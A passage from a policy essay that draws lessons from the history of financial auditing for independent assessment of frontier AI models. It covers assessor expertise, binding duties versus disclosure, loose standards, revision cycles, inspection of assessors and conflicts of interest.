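The accounting history may be too optimistic a guide to AI audits, because the knowledge auditors lacked was available from others. The programmer who wrote the payroll program could explain it to the auditor. AI developers train their models without specifying each behavior, so their own experts can't always explain what a model does. Courses won't teach assessors what nobody knows yet. Automated tests can spread the available expertise more widely, but METR's investigators still had to catch mistakes made by the AI models that helped them.

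Some of the remedies are organizational. A mixed team can cover more subjects than one person, if a lead assessor takes responsibility for the whole result, as SAS 48 required of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification, with additional ones in specialties such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. An examining body could give candidates models with planted flaws and count the flaws they miss and the false alarms they raise. This would be more informative than asking assessors to rate themselves.

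### Duties change practice more than advice does

Davis's book gave auditors detailed advice in 1968, but most of them probably didn't do what SAS 3 required until the 1980s, so a binding rule was not enough by itself. Auditors of larger listed companies began testing controls every year only after Congress required it and the PCAOB began inspecting their work.

New York's RAISE Act imposes a much weaker duty because it requires only disclosure. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that the act does not specify who may do an assessment or require anyone to give the results to regulators. A developer could therefore comply even if it hired careless evaluators.

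SOC 2 reports are the best counterexample to this lesson, since customer demand was enough to spread them. Similar demand may be starting for AI assurance. The technology industry body techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors are asking for assurance evidence and that insurers are considering it in their decisions. But customers and investors mainly protect themselves. OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay for an audit that might have protected Hugging Face, so the law is needed more where the victims are outsiders.

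A standard can also be so loose that following it means little. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied software that US crime laboratories use to analyze DNA. The software compares a person's DNA with a crime-scene sample, which may contain DNA from several people, and calculates how strongly the evidence supports a match. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes what the tests should cover.

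Jin and colleagues examined five published test reports and concluded that all five could count as complying with the ASB 018 standard, but none fully met its goals. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to find out where the software fails and not use it there. For example, if the results became unreliable with DNA from four people, a laboratory should use the software only on samples with DNA from three or fewer. The reports set no such limits. Jin and colleagues trace this partly to instructions to "address" or "consider" a subject, which a laboratory can follow with little or no testing. At least one federal court has nevertheless treated compliance as a reason to admit the software's results.

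Five reports can't show how common the problem is, and the laboratories were testing software they wanted to use themselves. Still, an AI law could easily repeat the mistake by telling developers to "consider" dangerous capabilities. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who is responsible for each step and the minimum they must do. A rule for AI could require an assessor to run a named test at least 1,000 times, report the failure rate and list the uses the test did not cover.

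### Standards need a date or trigger for revision

The AICPA issued SAS 3 in December 1974 and replaced it with SAS 48 in July 1984, about 3,500 days later. The number of AI models released over that length of time would be 3,500 divided by the number of days between releases.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 on November 9.

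| Pace of release | Days between models | Models in one 3,500-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | About 390 | 9 |
| Estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues | 110 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | 76.5 on average | 46 |

The count of 46 probably exaggerates the problem, because not every update changes what assessors need to test. The count of nine understates it, because OpenAI released other models between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Even one new generation can make a big difference. According to Axios, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

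Manheim and colleagues doubted in 2024 that an AI standard would remain adequate for even a year. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a tool for creating them. If a standard should cover no more than three releases, and releases come 110 days apart, someone has to revise it every 11 months. The AICPA took about five months just to turn the first public draft of SAS 3 into a final text.

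Constant revision would require assessors to keep learning new tests, make results from different years hard to compare, and give developers regular chances to lobby for easier tests. Much of a good standard also stays useful for a long time. The PCAOB's 2010 list of technology risks was nearly the same as the AICPA's 2001 list.

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining lasting goals with methods that change. The duties to give assessors access and keep records could stay in force indefinitely, while the list of required tests came up for revision every year. A serious incident, a model that crossed a danger threshold, or a test that nearly every new model passed could trigger an earlier revision. If the standard-setters missed their deadline, the old tests should remain compulsory so that developers are not left without required tests, and assessors should have to report what those tests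 no longer cover.

### Assessors need inspection too

For decades, accountants mostly oversaw one another, and David Friehling, Madoff's auditor, avoided even this peer review. Outside reviewers have since found many problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden, in the financial audits that the PCAOB inspects and in New York City's published bias audits.

AI has a shortage of people who could serve as inspectors. If there were 300 frontier specialists and an inspection body hired 30, a tenth fewer people would be available to do assessments. Many of the inspectors would also have worked with the people they were inspecting.

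Inspection could be easier in other ways. PCAOB inspectors mostly have to judge an audit from its files, but an AI inspector could rerun an assessor's tests if the assessor had saved them and the developer had kept the model. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to document their methods well enough to make this possible. The inspection body they propose would be a nonprofit, and its standards would need government approval. To prevent capture, more than one government could appoint its board, and many board members should come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

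The large accounting firms have commercial reasons to enter this market. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were hurrying to develop AI assurance services. In August 2026, Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded range of services that includes both assurance and advice on designing AI controls.

Selling auditing and consulting to the same client can create a conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the firm ended up auditing work it had helped design. Independence rules now limit such arrangements for accountants, but an AI assessor from another profession may not have to follow them.

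Audit firms are also becoming heavy users of AI. Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026) reports that EY plans to use AI agents in every step of its financial audits within about two years. A firm that relied on a developer's models while also assessing that developer would have another reason to avoid a dispute with it.

### What other industries add

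Accounting is only one possible model. Brundage and colleagues also draw on five other fields, and each comparison has its limits.

| Field | What AI assessors could borrow | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Food safety | Independent tests at several stages, using different methods | Food safety has more than a century of science behind it |
| Consumer products | Self-declaration for ordinary products and outside approval for high-risk ones | Most products change less after sale than an AI system does |
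| Safety engineering | Examining the organization as well as the machine, and learning from near-misses | Engineers can usually explain the parts they designed |
| Aviation | Limits on manufacturers certifying their own work | Aviation certification takes months, but AI assessors often have only weeks |
| Penetration testing | Hired experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses | A failed attack doesn't rule out success by a stronger attacker |

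The clearest warning about self-assessment comes from aviation. Boeing certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, with some employees acting on the US regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39 percent of those surveyed perceived undue pressure from managers. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Most AI developers also rely mainly on their own staff to assess their systems, and many don't need a regulator's approval.

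Penetration testing may be the most useful model in the short term, because it depends less on agreed criteria. Experts may disagree about how secure a system should be, but they can agree that a tester who manages to steal the customer database has found a problem. Likewise, an AI assessor who gets a model to give working instructions for an attack has found something important.

The history of product testing gives some reason to hope that the shortage of assessors will ease. Brundage and colleagues note that large testing laboratories developed once manufacturers needed their services, though regulators often had to make testing compulsory before every manufacturer took part.

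### Old frameworks, new institutions and empty certificates

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered borrowing from financial auditing in a March 2024 study. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) collected several ideas from public comments, including an oversight board like the PCAOB and a federal regulator with authority across industries. Another idea would have required listed companies involved in AI to assess their controls over AI risk every year and have auditors examine the assessment, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for financial controls.

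NTIA considered the arrangements for auditing standards "relatively effective", though it acknowledged that they had critics. Its most favorable quotations came from PwC, an accounting firm with an interest in the matter. PwC called financial reporting the "gold standard" and said it offered AI a "valuable skeleton". The study identified PwC as the source of the second comment only in a footnote.

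Brown argues that the necessary framework already exists in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It defines the roles of everyone involved, requires the assessor to be independent and explains how to report a conclusion. The European Commission used it as a benchmark for the annual audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In those audits, the large accounting firms could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, and each firm had to develop its own criteria.

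Brown's company sells audits under ISAE 3000 and had campaigned for the Commission to use it. His argument about the framework is still reasonable, because AI assessors gain little from inventing their own definition of independence. But most of the work is in writing the missing criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on AI in larger systems and found that fewer than 5 percent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and over 66 percent were concepts or proposals. SAS 70 also shows the risk of using a familiar framework beyond its purpose, since customers treated reports on accounting controls as evidence of security.

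Manheim and colleagues think that writing more standards could do harm, because inconsistent ones would multiply and quickly go out of date. They propose a permanent board to develop and update assessment methods, and compare it with the bodies that oversee accounting, medicines and nuclear power. The history of accounting only partly supports this idea. The AICPA had a standards committee or board throughout the ten years between SAS 3 and SAS 48, so a permanent institution doesn't guarantee quick revision. The proposed board would also need deadlines and enough technical staff to meet them.

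Others worry about acting too soon. The UK government warned that certifying assessment methods could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and thought that regulating the profession immediately might be premature. It cited a survey in which certification under one international computer security scheme took six months to a year on average. An AI developer that releases a model every 110 days could release one to three more while waiting that long. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen, who works on AI governance, warned that unclear requirements could produce box-ticking and false confidence.

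According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), several business groups made a related argument to the US government: mature standards did not exist, and audits could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Supporters replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing AI. NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable and favored mandatory independent evaluations where the risks warranted them.

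The warnings about acting too soon apply more strongly to certificates than to assessments. A certificate needs an agreed pass mark, but an assessor can publish useful findings without one. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum score, and its main problems were missing data, broad exemptions and poor enforcement. Lawmakers could therefore require assessments of frontier models now, with clear rules on access and reporting, and delay certificates until assessors agree on a pass mark.
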